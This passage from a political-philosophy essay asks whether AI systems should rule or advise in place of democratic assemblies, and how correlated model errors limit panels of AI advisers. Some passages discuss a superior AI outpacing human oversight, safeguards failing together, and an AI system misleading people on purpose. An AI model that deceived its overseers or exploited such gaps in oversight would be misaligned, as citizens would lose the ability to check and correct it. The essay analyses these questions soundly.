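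That leaves the claim about authority, which Estlund rejects as the expert/boss fallacy. Brennan doesn't need that claim, because his competence principle only rules out incompetent decision-makers, and a competent electorate would satisfy it. Landemore's position is more vulnerable, because her answer to epistocrats is that nobody knows better than the group across the whole range of political problems. In the invented example of ten kinds of problem, an AI system that succeeded 90% of the time on all of them would do better than either the specialists or the mixed assembly. Rost (2026) adds in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that Landemore's argument assumes minds of broadly the same kind, and that it is an open question whether diverse people would also outperform a very different mind.

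### Collective moral achievement

Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to AI rule, and several do seem to be about human rulers. The demographic objection concerns the traits of the people who get extra votes, and an AI system has no class or race. AI rule also would not place some citizens below others, since all would have the same number of votes.

An AI system's answers might serve the company that made it or repeat prejudices in its training data. A defender of the system can stipulate that it makes fewer mistakes than anyone despite these biases. But citizens still have to find out whether a particular system is that accurate, and the stipulation doesn't help them do so.

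Donahue's own objection applies even to an AI system that judges better than any group of people. His Collective Moral Achievement Objection holds that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as distinct from the individuals in it, an adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. For example, one country's citizens might argue about forced labour for thirty years and finally vote to abolish it, while in another country an AI system abolishes it on its first day in power. The labourers go free in both countries, and people in the second can still be brave and kind in their own lives, but only the first country's citizens have put right a wrong together.

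This objection identifies a real loss, but the labourers in the first country could fairly ask why they had to wait thirty years for other people's achievement. It also has little force against a system that would prevent extinction, because people who no longer exist cannot achieve anything. And since a country that votes to keep forced labour has achieved nothing, the objection favours democracy only where citizens decide well reasonably often.

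It also assumes that a people's record as a collective matters. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, doubts that this is easy to defend. He thinks that even if a collective can be a genuine agent, showing that it deserves moral concern apart from its members would take a further argument. Donahue could perhaps answer that the achievement matters to the members themselves, as a team's victory matters to its players. On this reasoning, a country would lose little by letting an AI system time its traffic lights, but much more by letting it write the law on assisted dying.

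### Would citizens have to accept it?

Estlund's requirement that authority be acceptable to all qualified points of view would still apply. He feared that educated people might have a hidden trait that distorts their judgment, and training could leave an AI system with one too. A citizen could suspect this without being crazy or vicious. Mill wrote, in a passage Estlund quotes, that one person's superior influence should rest on grounds that the other "can comprehend", and a system whose reasoning nobody can follow would find that condition hard to meet.

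A long public record might make the suspicion less reasonable. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. People have to judge its record, but they don't have to understand its reasoning. Rost sees this as a narrower way an AI system might gain authority, but notes that Raz limits it to cases where people can still judge the results for themselves. People can judge weather forecasts this way, but they can hardly judge a prediction that a rare catastrophe won't happen.

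Rost argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A legislature that hands control of interest rates to a central bank can monitor the bank and take the power back. But a vastly more capable AI system would understand the legislature much better than the legislature understood it. Rost tests such a system, with limited powers, against six conditions and finds structural failures on four. Better institutions might fix two of these by limiting the system's remit and ensuring that government could cope under stress. The other two need new theory to explain how to justify decisions that people can't understand, and how people can be free under a power, even a benevolent one, that they can't effectively contest. Separate safeguards would also tend to fail together, because they all depend on the same human ability to oversee the system.

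Estlund's requirement therefore seems to block AI rule as long as people can't judge the system for themselves, though it may not do so forever. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* acknowledges that if experts could justify both the values they gave an AI system and its power to impose them, the argument for public control as a protection against coercion would lose its force.

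A pure proceduralist can object to rule by an AI system, however accurate it is, because nobody had a fair part in its decisions. But the objection fails if she values only equal influence, because every adult would have the same influence under AI rule, namely none, just as with a coin flip. To object, she has to value people's participation in making the rules they live under or, like Peter, the way public argument shapes what they want.

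In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund argues that even these defences must account for large differences in competence. An adult's right to run her own life doesn't depend on her running it well, yet parents may overrule a small child. If the right to an equal say in politics works the same way, it might be overridden when some alternative would make enormously better decisions. Estlund thinks democrats need to answer this argument, though he doesn't claim that they can't.

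His comparison suggests part of the answer. A wiser neighbour may not take over a competent adult's affairs just because he would manage them better. The adult would first have to fall below some threshold of competence, so an AI system's better judgment wouldn't be enough if voters were competent. But Estlund adds that people have less protection from interference when their choices affect others, as political choices do. This applies especially to a vote to let a company take risks with everybody's life.

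### Ruler, adviser and aid

An AI system can be useful without ruling. As an adviser, it would estimate how likely the safeguards are to fail, and officials or citizens would decide what to do. As an aid to deliberation, it would translate, summarise and show people where they agree, without giving an answer of its own. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) accepts AI-generated accounts of what a public thinks as aids to self-discovery, but argues that making them binding would be "profoundly disempowering".

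An AI adviser can become a ruler without any change in the law. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy* warns of blind deference, since few people would feel qualified to resist a judgement that others call superintelligent. A minister who overrules the system and turns out to be wrong may lose her job, while one who follows it can blame the system. If ministers always follow it for that reason, the objections to AI rule apply to an AI adviser too. Consulting several systems seems likely to help, because a minister who hears conflicting advice has to think for herself.

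### How much five advisers add

If several AI advisers are competent and err independently, Condorcet's theorem applies to them. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* shows that members of a bigger panel also disagree with each other more often. With twenty advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but at least two advisers are on each side in 61% of cases. A minister who took every split as a sign of failure would often reject good advice.

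A majority's judgment deserves less trust when the vote is close. If each of fourteen advisers is right 70% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.938 before anyone sees the votes, but only 0.845 if they divide eight to six. The same work recommends keeping a minority's warning visible if it points to a serious risk, as it would if two of the fourteen advisers thought the safeguards would fail. It covers only questions with a true answer, so it can't be used to work out how a panel should settle what is fair.

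Real AI models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. Models from the same company or of similar size made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even after allowing for company and size.

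In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The panel was worth only about 2.2 independent votes, and five models alone were worth 1.96. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for independent judges of the same quality. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Human judges were worth between four and six independent votes by the same measure. But that comparison is biased toward people, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said, so an error that most people shared counted as correct.

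Newer models are more accurate but not more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

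*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a way to estimate what this does to a majority. If each adviser is right with probability p and the panel is worth N independent votes, the majority is right with probability of about

$$\Phi\left(\frac{p-\tfrac12}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. For five advisers who are each right 80% of the time, this gives:

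| Correlation between errors | Independent votes the panel is worth | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95% |
| 0.39, as among the nine models | 2.0 | 85% |
| 0.56, as among the three newer models | 1.5 | 82% |

The formula is rough for so few votes, giving 77% instead of 80% for a single adviser. But it shows why four extra opinions may add only a few percentage points.

They may also make the advice worse if one adviser is better than the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

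Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 questions with known outcomes to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both say 50% will be equally wrong whatever happens. The models were much less accurate than the crowd of human forecasters on the same questions. Spiro found no clear sign that the crowd's forecasts had moved towards the models' after ChatGPT appeared, but the study was too small to detect a modest effect.

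A panel can help if its members work from different material. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers sorted speakers at city council meetings using the same underlying model but different inputs. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were ones the other two did not make, and the majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single classifier. A government would therefore probably gain more by giving its advisers different evidence about the safeguards than by buying the same advice from five companies.

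### Checking the advice

On 98.4% of the Colombian legal questions, at least one of the fifteen models had the right answer. A person who could recognise it would do far better than the majority of the models. Citizens can therefore use AI advice well only if they remain competent enough to check it.

Furlanis and Cerovac (2025) raise a similar concern in *Human-AI Political Symbiosis*. They think the quality of democratic decisions depends on citizens' abilities as well as on procedures, and that people are tempted to rely on convenient AI summaries and disregard other credible sources. Since education and regulation have not solved the problem, Furlanis and Cerovac want people and AI to strengthen each other's abilities. AI is a useful tool in the weak form of this partnership, while in the strong form democracy survives only because people and AI depend on each other. The weak form seems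 safer, because citizens who can't judge anything without an AI system also can't judge whether that system is reliable.

Checking is easy for a lawyer who can look up the statute. It is much less reliable on hard questions. Suppose that an adviser is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and that an assembly overrules 60% of its wrong answers but also 10% of its right ones. The final decision is then right with probability

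$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.6 = 0.885$$

so the checking makes it worse. To break even, the assembly could overrule only about 3% of the right answers. If the adviser were right 99% of the time, it could overrule only about 0.6% of them. The better the adviser, the more precise its checkers have to be.

The assembly's checks could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did more than about three times the harm of rejecting a right one. That may well be true when the adviser's answer is that safeguards against a catastrophe are adequate. Checking also protects against a system that misleads people on purpose, but only if the people checking can detect the deception.

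Hossain and colleagues suggest keeping a small set of questions with trusted answers and using it to measure how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share. People could test an AI adviser this way without being able to answer the hardest questions themselves. But like any calibration on easier questions, this gives little evidence about whether safeguards will hold for ten years.

### Defending participation by its results

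Organisers who argue that a government should give assemblies power because assemblies decide well invite a comparison with AI systems. Assemblies might do better today on questions such as how scams work or what a neighbourhood needs, but organisers can't promise that they still will in ten years. If AI systems do better by then, an argument based on results gives organisers no reason to object if the government replaces the assembly with one.

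Epistemic democrats can still argue that people would improve AI advice because people and AI systems make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that a majority vote of six leading models was right 90.0% of the time, and that adding five much weaker but different models raised this to 91.5%. People might help in the same way. But the three most accurate models did better without the others, at 93.3%, and a few hundred well-chosen people could probably supply the variety. This would be a reason to keep some people involved, not to give everyone a say.

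Some reasons for letting an assembly decide don't depend on its accuracy, so they would still hold if an AI system judged better. People may reasonably refuse an authority that they can't assess, want a say in their own laws, or value correcting a wrong together. Organisers who rely on these reasons have to admit that an assembly will sometimes decide worse than the system would, and say that it should decide anyway. They also have to say how much worse would be too much, especially when, as with the company's training run, a mistake could kill people who had no part in the decision.
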